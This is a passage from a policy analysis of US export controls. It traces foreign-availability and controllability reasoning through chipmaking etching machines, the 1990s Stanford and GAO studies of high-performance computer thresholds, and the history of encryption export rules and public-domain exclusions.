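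A year later, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restored a national security control on etching machines themselves in *Export Controls on Semiconductor Manufacturing Items* (2023), which took effect on 17 November 2023. Much of the new entry concerns a newer transistor design, in which the gate that switches the current surrounds thin layers of silicon. To make one, a factory has to remove silicon-germanium from between the layers by etching sideways, without damaging the silicon. BIS therefore listed certain isotropic machines, which etch in all directions and which the old entry had not covered. It also listed wet etching machines that remove silicon-germanium at least 100 times as fast as silicon. The anisotropic machines on the new list include ones that use pulsed plasma or remove about one layer of atoms at a time.

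In the same document, BIS accepted that countries outside Wassenaar were supplying the older machines in 2015, but said that only Wassenaar members supplied the new "atomically precise" ones. Both statements can be true, because a finding of foreign availability applies to one specification at one time. BIS had similarly removed the contents of the paragraph on deposition machines because of technological progress and foreign availability, and then added newer machines to it.

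The standard of proof was much lower the second time, however. SEMI had to document its claim about Chinese supply, and officials travelled to China to check it. BIS published no evidence for its statement about the new machines, although it did ask for comments on changes in foreign availability. It was also willing to correct entries that caught old equipment, and dropped a type of deposition machine after a company pointed out that factories had long used it for 65 nm chips.

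BIS also changed its response to Chinese production. In 2015 it treated the existence of Chinese machines as a reason to stop controlling American ones. The 2022 and 2023 rules restricted exports of parts and other listed items to Chinese companies that build chipmaking equipment, because BIS feared that Chinese-made machines would undermine its controls on chip factories. One company objected that the basic equipment was already widely available in China, so the restriction would fail even if US allies joined it. BIS answered only that it gave priority to coordinating with other governments.

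For a US firm selling to China, the requirements changed as follows.

| Period | When an etching machine needed a US licence |
|---|---|
| Until May 2015 | It met the 65 nm and 10% limits |
| May 2015 to September 2016 | It met those limits and the sale did not qualify for the civil exception |
| September 2016 to October 2022 | The buyer or its use of the machine was restricted, as with SMIC from December 2020 |
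| October 2022 to November 2023 | As before, or the machine was going to an advanced chip factory |
| Since November 2023 | As before, or the machine meets the new specifications |

A second claim like SEMI's would probably achieve less. BIS now controls the new machines for regional stability as well as national security, and the foreign availability procedure does not cover regional stability controls. An exporter whose claim succeeded would therefore still need a licence.

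### US and allied controls in 2026

The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* added more chipmaking equipment to US controls in December 2024. According to ChinaTalk's *Will the MATCH Act Change Chip Controls?*, the United States had made no further substantive change by mid-2026. Japan and the Netherlands have tightened their own rules but still let their companies service machines in China's advanced factories, which US firms may not do. Tokyo Electron, the Japanese toolmaker, can therefore maintain etching machines there.

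ChinaTalk also judges that Chinese etching and deposition machines are at or near the level that advanced chips require. They may process fewer wafers, and Chinese firms could not quickly build enough of them to replace Tokyo Electron's. On this account, Chinese machines might now be comparable in quality but not available in sufficient quantity. BIS's 2023 statement that only Wassenaar members make such equipment may already be out of date for some of these machines.

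Congress is considering whether to write the controls into law. *Ricketts, Kim to Introduce MATCH Act* (Office of Senator Pete Ricketts, 2026) describes a bill against sales of "chokepoint" equipment that adversaries "cannot build themselves", which is close to a foreign availability test. *Leader Schumer and Senators Kim, Ricketts, Risch Introduce MATCH Act* (Senate Democrats) explains that the bill as introduced would have banned sales throughout China of immersion lithography systems and cryogenic etching tools, which work at very low temperatures. An amendment then removed the blanket ban on the etching tools, according to *Congress moves to strip Commerce of chip export discretion* (Tom's Hardware). Allies would have 150 days to adopt matching controls before Washington applied its own to their companies.

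The House Foreign Affairs Committee advanced the Multilateral Alignment of Technology Controls on Hardware (MATCH) Act of 2026 on 22 April (AIP, 2026). The committee text would require agencies to identify chokepoint equipment within 90 days and again every year for five years (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). A draft amendment posted in June contains the same review (U.S. House of Representatives, 2026). Yearly reviews make sense when a rival's products keep improving. But ChinaTalk notes that the bill would also oblige future presidents to keep the existing controls, including those on etching machines. Officials could then find that China makes a machine itself and have no power to lift the controls on it.

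### Did decontrol help a rival?

There is good evidence that decontrol was right for the old specification. Officials saw a Chinese machine at work in a Chinese foundry, and BIS did not restore the national security control on that specification in 2023. The finding settled nothing about the next specification, but the deletion also freed finer machines from the national security control for the following seven years.

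The other reading is that decontrol strengthened a rival's industry, but its effects on chipmakers and toolmakers differed. Chinese chipmakers probably gained, since they could buy American machines with less delay. Chinese toolmakers faced stronger competition from American firms in China, but they could also obtain more American technology. One toolmaker, AMEC, already had access to some of it. Visual Compliance's *Amendments to Existing Validated End User Authorizations* (2015) shows that AMEC was a "validated end user", a buyer that BIS has approved in advance to receive certain controlled items.

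CSIS found that research spending by China's large toolmakers grew very fast from 2015, both before and after the new US controls. Decontrol began in 2015, but in the same year AMEC received an investment from China's state chip fund, and a government roadmap called for Chinese firms to supply half of the country's equipment for 90 to 32 nm chips before 2020. China had been pursuing self-sufficiency in chips since at least 2006. State support therefore looks like the larger cause of the growth, though the timing alone cannot rule out a contribution from decontrol.

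It is also hard to judge the effect of decontrol by comparing types of machine. Chinese firms are strong in etching, where the national security control lapsed for years, and weak in advanced lithography, where it stayed in place. But Wassenaar decontrolled etching machines because China could already make them, and lithography is harder to master. Ion implanters, which fire charged atoms into silicon, might be a fairer comparison, because they were on the British list in 1994 and still on the American one in 2023. If Chinese etching firms pulled ahead of Chinese implanter firms that had started at a similar level with similar subsidies, decontrol would look more important.

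The most useful evidence would be BIS's licensing records from before 2015. If officials were approving almost every sale of these machines to China, decontrol mainly saved paperwork. If they were refusing the finer machines, Chinese factories gained something they could not have bought before. Sales figures covering only etching machines would then show whether American firms took customers from AMEC. It would be harder to find out how much American know-how went into AMEC's later products, because exporters did not have to report technology they sent electronically or passed on in conversation under CIV. BIS acknowledged in 2020 that it had no readily available data on such transfers.

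## What makes an item controllable, from the computer studies of the 1990s

The dispute over etching machines was about what China could make, and officials did not have to settle whether the United States could keep its own machines from a particular buyer. They had faced that question in the 1990s over powerful computers. Few foreign firms could match the American computers, but US makers were selling more of them every year, often through dealers who did not report where each one went.

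In 1995, the Commerce and Defense Departments asked Stanford University to study the problem. *Building on the Basics* (Goodman, Wolcott and Burkhart, 1995) sets out the fullest method yet for judging controllability. In about three months, Goodman and his colleagues interviewed engineers who used large computers for military work, went through Defense Department records on about 700 applications, and collected sales information from manufacturers. They wanted a method that others could repeat every year, because until then the limits had changed only after long quarrels between industry and government agencies.

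Regulators measured computers in millions of theoretical operations per second (MTOPS), calculated from the hardware alone. An ordinary office PC of 1998 was rated at about 400 MTOPS. A machine above the threshold needed a licence or special safeguards.

According to Goodman and his co-authors, such a threshold makes sense only if some important military problems need powerful computers, some countries of concern have the skill to work on those problems, and the computers have features that let governments control them. A control has no purpose if either of the first two conditions fails, and nobody can enforce it if the third fails.

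### The features

The study treats controllability as a matter of degree. Officials could track almost any machine if they spent enough, so a computer becomes uncontrollable when tracking it costs more than government and industry will tolerate. These features raise or lower that cost.

| Feature | Easier to control | Harder to control |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Needs liquid cooling and a special power supply | Fits in a rack or on a desk in an ordinary room |
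| Price of the smallest version | Over $1 million | Under about $500,000, which a university department can afford |
| Number installed | A dozen | Tens of thousands |
| Sales channel | The maker ships to each customer | Dealers buy in bulk and find the customers themselves |
| Dependence on the maker | The maker's staff service the machine and see how the owner uses it | The owner runs it for years without help |
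| Ease of upgrading | The maker has to send engineers | The owner plugs in more processors |
| Age | New, and still with its first owner | Several years old, and for sale second-hand |

Companies' estimates of how many machines they could track without difficulty ranged from about 200 to several thousand.

Upgrading caused a different problem, because buyers could make a computer more powerful after the sale. In 1994 Silicon Graphics sold a two-processor version of one computer for $128,000 and the full 18-processor version for $1.2 million. A buyer could order a small version, which needed no licence, and add processors later. Owners of one Cray model could add them while the machine was running. Both companies were confident that they knew where nearly all their machines were, but neither knew how many processors each one now contained. Goodman and colleagues therefore classed these machines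 as the most powerful uncontrollable computers of mid-1995.

They also assumed that a model became uncontrollable about two years after its first shipment, once many copies were in use and a second-hand market had formed. This let them forecast in 1995 which machines would be uncontrollable in 1997, since those machines were already on sale. They admitted that the delay might be only one year for some models.

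### The lower and upper bounds

The lower bound of controllability, L, is the performance of the most powerful computer whose spread governments can no longer control. It has two possible sources. One is the best Western machine that leaks too easily, with performance C. The other is the best machine that countries of concern can build themselves or buy from suppliers outside the control, with performance F. The larger figure sets the bound:

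L = max(C, F)

The upper bound, U, comes from military applications. For each application, the researchers asked engineers for the smallest computer that would still do the job, which was an unfamiliar question for people who always wanted a bigger one. U is the lowest of these requirements that still lies above L. A threshold T is defensible only if

L ≤ T ≤ U

If T is below L, exporters have to apply for licences for machines that a determined buyer can get anyway. If T is above U, the government exempts from licensing a computer that it could have controlled and that an important application requires.

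L, the lower bound, rises every year as ordinary computers improve. When it passes the computing requirement of an application, export controls can no longer deny anyone the hardware for that application, and U moves up to the requirement of the next one. Once L has passed the requirements of every application worth protecting, no threshold works. The method also fails if ordinary machines come close to the most powerful ones, because little is then left to control. That was not yet a problem in June 1995, when at least 250 of the world's 500 most powerful installed computers were above L.

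### The rule with the figures of 1995

The study found two groups of demanding applications. The first began at about 7,000 MTOPS and included acoustic sensor development, radar image processing and shipboard infrared systems that search for targets. The second began at about 10,000 MTOPS and included military weather forecasting and nuclear blast simulation. Comparing these thresholds with the forecasts for L gives the following ranges.

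| Year | L (MTOPS) | U (MTOPS) | Defensible thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1995 | 4,200 | About 7,000 | 4,200 to 7,000 |
| 1996 | 4,800 | About 7,000 | 4,800 to 7,000 |
| 1997 | 7,600 | About 10,000 | 7,600 to 10,000 |
| Before 2000 | Over 16,000 | Above both groups | None, unless more demanding applications remain or appear |

The 1997 row is slightly simplified, since the first group extended to about 8,000 MTOPS and a few of its members may have stayed out of reach for longer. The authors also expected new applications to keep appearing at the top of the performance range, as had always happened.

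Within the range, the choice depends on how cautious a government wants to be. A threshold close to L covers every machine that can be controlled. One just below U protects the same applications and burdens fewer sales. In 1995 very few applications lay between 4,000 and 7,000 MTOPS, so raising the threshold from the bottom of that range to the top would have given up control of very few applications. It would also have added few sales at first, because makers had sold only several tens of machines at around 7,000 MTOPS worldwide. A government can also set the threshold above a performance level with many buyers, even if this gives up control of a few applications.

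Controls could no longer protect most military computing. A large share of the research and testing applications needed less than 1,000 MTOPS, as did much of the work that governments had always cited to justify the controls. For example, the study found that the computing power needed to design a nuclear weapon that would explode was already beyond control.

U is the weaker of the two bounds, because the researchers derived it from American applications. The study conceded that foreign scientists with poor hardware may find more efficient methods and need less computing power. Their other knowledge also affects what they can do with a given machine. A 1998 Department of Energy study, which GAO summarised, judged that India and Pakistan might make better use of computers of 1,000 to 4,000 MTOPS after their nuclear tests that May, because they now had test data. A personal computer was enough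 for a first, crude weapon.

### The thresholds of 1996

President Clinton announced new limits on computer exports in October 1995, which took effect in January 1996. They divided the world into four tiers. Exports to Western Europe, Japan and a few other allies needed no licence for any computer. Exports to countries such as South Korea and Brazil needed one above 10,000 MTOPS. In a third tier of 50 countries, including Russia, China and India, a licence was required above 7,000 MTOPS for civilian buyers and from 2,000 MTOPS for military buyers or those linked to weapons proliferation. The fourth tier, which included Iran and North Korea, remained under a virtual embargo.

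The civilian limit of 7,000 only just fits the rule for 1996, and the study's forecast implied that it would be out of date within a year or so. The study called for a review at least every twelve months, but the government did not change the limit until 1999.

The military limit of 2,000 was less than half of L, and officials could not explain to GAO how they had chosen it. One possible defence is that, as the study had said, a low threshold could trigger a closer look at individual sales. Another is that a licence rule for known weapons laboratories makes it an offence to supply them. The rule did not stop 17 American computers from reaching a Russian nuclear weapons laboratory, but it allowed prosecutors to bring a case against an IBM subsidiary, which pleaded guilty to export violations and was fined $8.5 million.

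Under the new limits, US exports of high-performance computers rose from 301 machines in fiscal year 1995 to 3,330 in 1997, while approved licences fell from 395 to 42. Some of that growth would have happened anyway, because the machines were getting cheaper and faster.

### GAO's objections

GAO reviewed the decision in 1998 and concluded that the Stanford study had no empirical evidence that computers at these levels were uncontrollable. The study never calculated the cost of control, so it could not show that the cost was intolerable. It also set vague limits for the features it used to judge controllability, such as a range of 200 to several thousand machines. GAO asked government agencies whether any country of concern had secretly upgraded an American machine beyond the legal limit, and they had no cases to report.

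Another objection was that the study described only American uses of the computers, although its instructions included assessing how countries of concern could use them. Its principal author told GAO that the government did not systematically collect the necessary data. The administration raised the thresholds without its own threat analysis, although the Defense Department insisted that it had considered the risks. In a companion report, GAO found that the government had worked out how particular countries might use the computers for nuclear weapons, but not for other purposes.

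William Reinsch, who ran export controls at the Commerce Department, answered these criticisms before a Senate subcommittee. He said the Stanford researchers held confidential company data they were not allowed to publish (U.S. Senate, *Senate Hearing 105-871*). That may be true, but it is an awkward defence of a method whose developers wanted it to be open and repeatable.

Reinsch also gave rough worldwide sales figures of thousands of computers at 1,000 to 5,000 MTOPS, a few thousand at 5,000 to 10,000, and some hundreds above that. If tracking becomes difficult somewhere between 200 and several thousand machines, L was probably near 10,000 MTOPS by 1998, which is about what the Stanford forecast implies. GAO's count of exports was lower, at 425 machines between 5,000 and 10,000 MTOPS from January 1996 to September 1997, but it left out sales within the United States and ended a year earlier,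 in a fast-growing market.

His testimony also allows a crude estimate of the missing cost. Congress had ordered inspectors to visit every computer above 2,000 MTOPS newly sold to the third tier, and Reinsch put the travel costs of a trip covering 20 machines at $30,000 to $40,000, or $1,500 to $2,000 per machine. The third tier had received 220 such computers by September 1997, so travel for one visit to each would have cost at most $440,000. For all 3,967 that the United States had exported since the new limits began, travel would have cost $6 million to $8 million. Both sums look tolerable compared with the price of the machines, which supports GAO's position.

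Money was one obstacle, and foreign governments' policies were another. About 72% of the exported computers went to the first tier, which included Britain, Germany and France. These three countries did not admit American inspectors, although they carried out their own checks. Foreign officials also told GAO that they did not enforce American limits on reselling computers that had left the United States without a licence. A German company could therefore sell its old machine to a buyer in Russia, and visiting every registered Russian customer would not reveal the sale.

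Inspectors had made about 66 visits in the third tier, and all but one were satisfactory. But they usually asked for a visit four to eight months after a computer arrived, when it should still have been in place even according to the Stanford study, whose claim was about machines two or more years old. Returning to the same customers after three years would have tested that claim, but neither GAO nor Commerce reported doing so.

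### The 1998 study

In the successor study, *High-Performance Computing, National Security Applications, and Export Control Policy*, Goodman, Wolcott and Homer (1998) kept the same premises and method and concluded that the controls were "still viable, although much weaker than in the past". They found plenty of military applications, but had more trouble finding any that mattered greatly to security, that a country of concern would be likely to pursue, and that needed a computer above the lower bound.

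They also proposed to deal with upgrading by having officials rate each computer at the highest performance it could reach, instead of its performance when it left the factory. The cheap two-processor machine would then count as a fully upgraded one. GAO took this proposal as evidence that the computers were controllable after all. The change would have removed one cause of leakage, but it would not have affected the second-hand market or the dealers. It shows that L depends partly on how governments write their rules.

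### Higher thresholds and clusters

The thresholds kept rising. Those in the table do not all have the same legal effect, but each was the main limit on sales to countries like Russia and China.

| Date | Threshold (MTOPS) | What it applied to |
|---|---|---|
| June 1991 | 195 | Definition of a supercomputer agreed with Japan |
| February 1994 | 1,500 | The same definition, revised |
| January 1996 | 7,000 | Civilian buyers in the third tier |
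| December 2000 | 28,000 (already in force) | Countries of concern |
| January 2001 | 85,000 | The third tier |
| January 2002 | 190,000 | Countries such as China, India and Russia |

From 1991 to 2002 the limit grew almost a thousandfold, doubling about every 13 months. The Commerce Department's *2002 Report on Foreign Policy Export Controls* (2002) records that the January 2001 increase also merged the two friendlier tiers, which let countries such as South Korea buy any computer without an individual licence.

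GAO objected to the reasoning at almost every step. In 1999 it found that the president's report to Congress implied more foreign supply than the 1998 study supported, since American companies and their partners still dominated the market. In February 2000 it complained that the government had not clearly defined "widely available" or "uncontrollable", and that neither term appeared in the law or the regulations. By then, officials were raising limits based on how manufacturers said their next mass-produced processors would perform, without waiting for them to be sold. After the limit rose to 190,000, GAO issued another report calling for a more thorough justification.

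Buyers could get around any limit on single machines by linking many ordinary computers into a cluster and dividing a problem among them. On paper, 69 office PCs of 1998 add up to 28,000 MTOPS, the threshold in force in 2000. Every part of a cluster can be an uncontrolled product, including free software from the internet.

The 1995 study anticipated this but left clusters out when it calculated L. The links between clustered computers were 10 to 100 times worse in capacity and delay than those inside a single large machine. Clusters therefore did well on problems that split into independent pieces, such as image analysis, and badly on weather prediction, where the processors constantly exchange results. A threshold based on total cluster performance would have freed from control large single machines that could do much more than clusters. Leaving clusters out was reasonable in 1995, but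 it made L too low for every application that clusters handled well, and the networks kept improving.

In December 2000 GAO called the control system ineffective because controls on individual machines could no longer stop countries of concern from building clusters that exceeded the limit. This seems at odds with its earlier reports. In 1998 GAO had criticized the government for relaxing controls without proof that the computers were uncontrollable. Both findings may have been right at the time, and in both cases GAO criticized the government's analysis. But the later finding makes the exact threshold much less important.

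### Why the unit changed

Clusters also exposed the weakness of MTOPS. Officials liked the unit because they could calculate it from a specification sheet, without running any software, which fit the Wassenaar criterion that entries be clear and objective. But computers that were good at very different things could get the same score. MTOPS did not reflect memory size and barely reflected how fast data moved between processors, and there was no approved way to calculate it for a cluster. In one NASA test, slightly over half of a set of standard programs were too big to run on any of the workstations tried, whatever the machines' theoretical speed.

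*High Performance Computers and Export Control Policy* (Fergusson, 2006), a January 2006 report for Congress, described complaints that MTOPS no longer reflected the technology and calls for a measure in teraflops, or trillions of floating-point operations per second. A few months later the United States adopted the weighted teraflop, which counts only high-precision arithmetic. It multiplies the speed of vector processors, the specialised kind found in traditional supercomputers, by 0.9 and that of other processors by 0.3. Under the new threshold of 0.75 weighted teraflops, a machine built from ordinary processors could reach 2.5 teraflops before it needed a licence, while one built from vector processors could reach only about 0.83.

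The weights therefore eased control on mass-market parts, which are the least controllable, and concentrated it on rarer ones. They did not stop a buyer from linking uncontrolled machines together.

### Technology as a control problem or a market

GAO and Commerce disagreed partly about numbers and partly about what export controls are for. Evans describes this wider disagreement in his thesis on Wassenaar. He writes that international controls assume governments can know whom to direct them against, control the transfer of technology across borders, and define the items. People who accept these assumptions see managing dual-use technology as a job for governments. Their rivals see it as a matter of markets, and ask what companies can sell and who will sell it if they do not. Evans finds that the first view dominates within Wassenaar, but that computers have been one of the hardest cases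 for it.

The assumptions about targets and transfers correspond closely to premises in the Stanford study. The study gives less attention to defining the item, because it accepted MTOPS for its calculations while listing the unit's faults. Evans gives definition equal weight, and the history of MTOPS supports him. By 2000 officials could measure any single computer precisely, but a buyer could assemble a more powerful system from parts that no entry covered.

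Reinsch told the U.S. Senate hearing that the armed forces accounted for less than 10% of computer makers' business, so the Pentagon depended on research that the companies paid for largely with their export earnings. He predicted that if controls shut American firms out of a market, Korean, Taiwanese and European rivals would be competing at the high end within 9 to 12 months. This is a good reason to count lost sales as harm to security, but it is less useful for choosing a threshold, because the same argument applies at 2,000 MTOPS and at 200,000. The forecast about rivals was also only a guess, and Reinsch had an interest in defending his department's policy.

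### Uncontrollable without a foreign supplier

The formula L = max(C, F) explains how GAO and Commerce could reach opposite conclusions about the same industry. GAO measured F. It found three Japanese makers that competed worldwide, along with one German and one British company, all in countries with controls similar to America's. Officials believed China's own computers reached about 2,500 MTOPS and India's about 2,000, and one Energy Department official said Russia had never built anything faster than 2,000. China had announced a 13,000 MTOPS machine, but US officials could not confirm it. On this evidence, F was probably about 2,500 MTOPS.

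Commerce meant C, the performance of American machines that the United States could no longer track. The Stanford forecast for 1997 was 7,600 MTOPS, about three times as high. Reinsch conceded that GAO had probably given "the right answer to the wrong question". Commerce had lifted controls on ordinary desktop computers in 1989 because foreign firms were making them, but in the late 1990s the machines that escaped control were mostly American.

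An item that only one country makes can therefore be uncontrollable, even though it fails the test for foreign availability. The U.S. government could not ask another government to cut off the supply of these computers, because the supply began in the United States.

Washington could also have regained control by requiring licences for sales to its closest allies as well. Reinsch raised this option but dismissed it. Those allies bought nearly three-quarters of the exported machines, and licensing the sales might have lowered C considerably, because officials would have known who owned each computer and could have set conditions on its resale. When Commerce called these computers uncontrollable, it meant that controlling them would have sacrificed more trade than it was willing to lose.

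## Encryption and other software already in the public domain

Even a computer that nobody could track had to be physically shipped, and its maker could produce only a limited number. Software, by contrast, can be copied at almost no cost, every copy works as well as the original, and copies can be sent abroad over a phone line without passing through customs.

Software is therefore a difficult case for both tests. Quantity hardly matters for foreign availability, because one copy of a program on a foreign server can supply everyone, and the program may well be American. Software is also hard to control on nearly all the features in the Stanford study, except dependence on the maker. Many buyers want a program that a known company supports, updates and builds into their other software. This gave the United States more influence over encryption than the ease of copying would suggest.

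### Encryption as a munition

Encryption scrambles data so that only someone with the right key can read it. Banks and companies use it to protect payments and trade secrets, but it also keeps intelligence agencies from reading the messages they intercept. A key is a string of bits (ones and zeros), and each extra bit doubles the number of keys an eavesdropper may have to try. Until 1996 the United States kept most strong encryption on its Munitions List, alongside weapons. The State Department readily released mass-market software only if its keys were 40 bits or shorter.

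In the National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996), a committee of experts reported finding no specific analysis behind the 40-bit figure. That January, a student at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology had broken a 40-bit key in eight days on one $83,000 graphics computer. The machine tested about 830,000 keys a second, so trying all 2^40 keys would have taken 15 days. The Data Encryption Standard (DES), which the committee thought good enough for most businesses, used 56-bit keys. There are 65,536 times as many 56-bit keys, so the same computer would have needed about 2,700 years to try them all.

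According to the committee, the controls had two purposes. One was to delay the spread of strong encryption, since senior intelligence officials accepted that they would lose ground in the long run. The other was to let the government see and influence what companies were building, because firms had to describe a product before exporting it. A control can serve both purposes even if some of the products it covers still get abroad.

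Export controls on encryption software had considerable gaps. The committee noted that a floppy disk with an encryption program on it looks like any other disk, and that a single copy taken abroad could be copied without limit. Firms could also get around the rules legally. For example, a US firm could sell a program's source code (the text that programmers write) without encryption, and a foreign partner could add it.

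Officials also had trouble defining the controlled item. In 1994 they ruled that a textbook containing complete encryption programs could be exported freely, but that the same programs on a diskette needed a licence. Philip Karn, a network engineer, had asked for both rulings to test the rules. In 1997 volunteers in Europe exploited the difference by scanning the printed source code of PGP, an American email encryption program, and rebuilding the program.

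### Counting foreign products

Opponents of the controls tried to prove foreign availability by counting products. Trusted Information Systems, a US security company, began a survey in 1993 and had found 656 foreign products from 29 countries by December 1997. Hoffman, Balenson and colleagues updated the survey for George Washington University in *Growing Development of Foreign Encryption Products* (1999) and counted 805 products from 35 countries. They posted a call for information to newsgroups and mailing lists and went through trade magazines and buyers' guides, but found most of the new products through web searches.

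At least 167 of the 805 products, about a fifth, used algorithms with longer keys than DES. Some fixed a weakness that the US rules had created. Baltimore Technologies, an Irish and British company, sold a program for people whose exported American browsers were limited to 40-bit keys. The program routed their web traffic through its own software, which used 128-bit keys.

The evidence on quality was weaker. Hoffman and colleagues judged foreign and American products to be comparable on average, based on foreign programs that researchers had bought or downloaded over the years. The National Research Council committee had earlier read brochures and manuals for some of the foreign products and found several that allowed dangerously short keys, including one that allowed a key of a single character. It had no reason to think that stand-alone American products were safer on average. But it noted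 that the survey company had obtained fewer than 10% of the products for which it held brochures. Brochures are weak evidence of comparable quality, which is part of the American four-part test.

Americans for Computer Privacy, an industry-backed group that campaigned against the controls, paid for part of the 1999 survey. Two of the survey's five authors worked for a company that sold security software. The survey's authors therefore had reason to count generously, but they listed every product, so anyone could check the total.

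Schneier, Seidel and Vijayakumar (2016) repeated the exercise in *A Worldwide Survey of Encryption Products*, during a dispute over laws that would make companies build in "backdoors" for the police. They collected about 600 products by asking readers of Schneier's blog and newsletter, and found more in Wikipedia lists, app stores and the code-sharing site GitHub. Of the 865 products they found, 304 were American, 546 were foreign and 15 were from countries they could not identify. Of the foreign products, 44% were free. They called the total a lower bound and judged the products' quality from marketing material.

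Very few of the products from 1999 were still on the list, so foreign supply did not depend on particular firms surviving. It did not depend on one country either, so diplomats could hardly negotiate an end to it. After the anonymous developers of the encryption program TrueCrypt abandoned it in 2014, other programmers continued it in at least three versions, based in France, Germany and Tanzania.

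Schneier and colleagues wrote that the 1999 survey had shown the controls did nothing to reduce the availability of encryption around the world. A count of products cannot show that, because nobody knows how many there would have been without the controls. It also does not measure how many people used the products.

### Available but seldom used

Supporters of the controls pointed out that much of the traffic agencies intercepted was unencrypted and that American products dominated the world market. The National Research Council committee agreed that the controls had slowed the use of encryption abroad. Foreign firms sold plenty of separate encryption programs, but very few built encryption into general-purpose software, and a government study in January 1996 had found no foreign examples. Separate programs are less convenient, so people use them less often.

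The committee also saw limits to this argument. Major powers designed their own ciphers, which no American control could affect. Few people used encryption even in the United States, where they could buy any product, so weak demand must explain part of the low use abroad.

These points suggest that the controls could not keep encryption from a government that wanted it, but could keep it out of everyday software. Whether foreign products made the controls ineffective therefore depends on what the United States was trying to do. The controls had already failed if the aim was to read the messages of a capable foreign ministry, but hundreds of little-used foreign programs did not defeat them if the aim was to keep most ordinary traffic readable for a few more years.

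The export rules also weakened security for some Americans. Netscape offered only the weaker export version of its browser for download, and because downloading was so convenient, that version became much more common in the United States than the strong one sold in shops. In 2015, after the export rules had ended, researchers found that many web servers still accepted the short 512-bit public keys of the 1990s export versions, and that attackers could trick modern browsers into using them.

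The National Research Council committee recommended relaxing the controls gradually but not abolishing them. It wanted 56-bit DES to become easily exportable at once, and it wanted the remaining controls to "buy time" for the intelligence agencies to adapt.

### Executive Order 13026

On 15 November 1996 President Clinton arranged to move commercial encryption from the Munitions List to the Commerce Department's list. This should have helped exporters who could show they had foreign competitors, because the law required the Commerce Department to consider foreign products, which the State Department could ignore when it licensed munitions.

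Executive Order 13026, *Administration of Export Controls on Encryption Products* (Clinton, 1996), provided that the foreign availability provisions of the 1979 Act would not apply to the transferred encryption products. Clinton determined that exporting them could harm national security and foreign policy "even where comparable products are or appear to be available" abroad. As he told Congress, the Secretary of Commerce could still consider foreign products in a particular case. But the Secretary did not have to approve a licence or lift a control because of them.

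Unlike an ordinary override, Clinton's order came before any finding of foreign availability, covered a whole class of products and had no end date. The encryption exemption in Part 768 comes from that order and was still in the Bureau of Industry and Security's rules in May 2026.

Clinton's second reason was that nobody could argue about foreign availability in public or in court without exposing classified information. This is plausible for individual products, since an official who proved that a foreign program was weak would be warning its users. The National Research Council committee, 13 of whose members had security clearance, had concluded a few months earlier that the public could debate encryption policy reasonably without classified information. But it accepted that such information was often important in specific cases, and an assessment of foreign products would be one. The need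 for secrecy is therefore a better reason to keep assessments closed than to stop doing them.

The order also settled the textbook and diskette problem in the government's favour. Clinton directed officials to control encryption software because of what it does, regardless of any information it might convey, and not to treat it as "technology". The Bureau of Export Administration's *Encryption Items Transferred From the U.S. Munitions List* (1996) put the transfer into effect on 30 December.

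According to the Federalist Society's *Encryption Technology*, companies could now export software with keys of up to 56 bits in return for submitting a plan to develop and sell products with key recovery, a feature that lets an authorised third party obtain the key.

### What changed in 2000, and what stayed

The Bureau of Export Administration's *Revisions to Encryption Items* (2000), published on 14 January, lifted most of these restrictions. Companies could export products with keys of any length to businesses and individuals in almost every country after a single technical review. They could also sell retail products to foreign governments. Programmers could post encryption source code on the internet if they told the agency where it was or sent a copy, and did not knowingly send it to any of seven embargoed countries.

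In October 2000 the Bureau of Export Administration dropped a 30-day wait for exports to the European Union and eight other countries, and stopped treating government buyers there differently. The same rule (Federal Register, 2000) lifted controls on free programs built from published source code. In 2002 the agency, by then renamed the Bureau of Industry and Security (2002), let companies export mass-market products with keys above 64 bits to most destinations without a licence after a 30-day review.

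Some published encryption programs stayed under control for another nine years, until the Bureau of Industry and Security (2011) released mass-market programs that were already public. Its reason was that anyone could download them without restriction, which had been equally true in 2000.

Encryption is still on the control lists. The Federal Register's *Export Administration Regulations Implementation of Wassenaar Arrangement 2019 Plenary Decisions* (2021) revised the encryption entries and the main licence exception again. Companies export most commercial products under that exception or as mass-market goods, though some products require a review first or reports to the government. Exporters still need a licence for nearly everything sent to embargoed countries and for certain sales to foreign governments, such as powerful network equipment for a government outside a list of friendly countries.

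### Whether the controls failed

Wolfe, in *The Myth of Superiority of American Encryption Products*, called encryption controls futile because strong products were readily available overseas. Officials in the 1990s responded to this argument that most foreign production was in friendly countries and that a small group of leading companies supplied much of the world's encryption.

Calling the controls futile goes too far if their aim was delay. The committee had good reasons to think that they slowed everyday use of encryption, and intelligence officials never expected them to last. It is harder to tell how long the delay was or what the agencies learned because of it, since that would take yearly figures for the share of intercepted traffic that was encrypted, and the agencies have not published any.

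The end of the controls is also weak evidence for the foreign availability test, because no formal finding of foreign availability brought it about. Software companies were lobbying hard, online commerce needed strong encryption everywhere, and the government risked losing in court. In May 1999 a federal appeals court ruled for the mathematician Daniel Bernstein that encryption source code was protected speech, although it later withdrew the ruling so that it could rehear the case. Foreign competition strengthened the companies' argument, but nobody can separate its effect from that of the other pressures.

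### Publication as an automatic test

Governments don't have to assess the availability of most other software, because their rules exclude anything already public. The General Software Note in the Wassenaar Arrangement's *List of Dual-Use Goods and Technologies and Munitions List* (2022) applies across the dual-use list. Under this note, members do not control software "in the public domain", including encryption software. Software is in the public domain if its owner has made it available without restrictions on further dissemination, and copyright does not count as such a restriction. The note also exempts ordinary retail software, other than encryption software, that users can install without much help from the supplier.

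The General Technology Note excludes public-domain technology in the same way, along with basic scientific research and the minimum information needed for a patent application. In export control, "technology" means the know-how for developing, making or using an item. The *EU list of dual use items* (2025) also has a public-domain exclusion, and the *Summary of 2025 amendments to Annex I to Regulation (EU) 2021/821* (2025) records no change to the general notes.

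In the United States, published items are not subject to the Export Administration Regulations (EAR). The eCFR's *§ 734.7 Published* defines unclassified software or technology as published once it is available to the public without restrictions on sharing it further. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *Encryption items not subject to the EAR* gives free apps posted online as a common example.

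These exclusions do the work of an availability test, but anyone can meet the conditions without asking an official.

| | Foreign availability assessment | Publication |
|---|---|---|
| Source | A supplier outside US jurisdiction | Anyone, including the item's American maker |
| Quantity | Enough to make the US control ineffective | One copy open to all |
| Quality | Comparable to the American item | No comparison, because it is the same item |
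| Who decides | The Secretary of Commerce, after an assessment | Whoever has the right to publish |
| Override | The president can keep the control | None |

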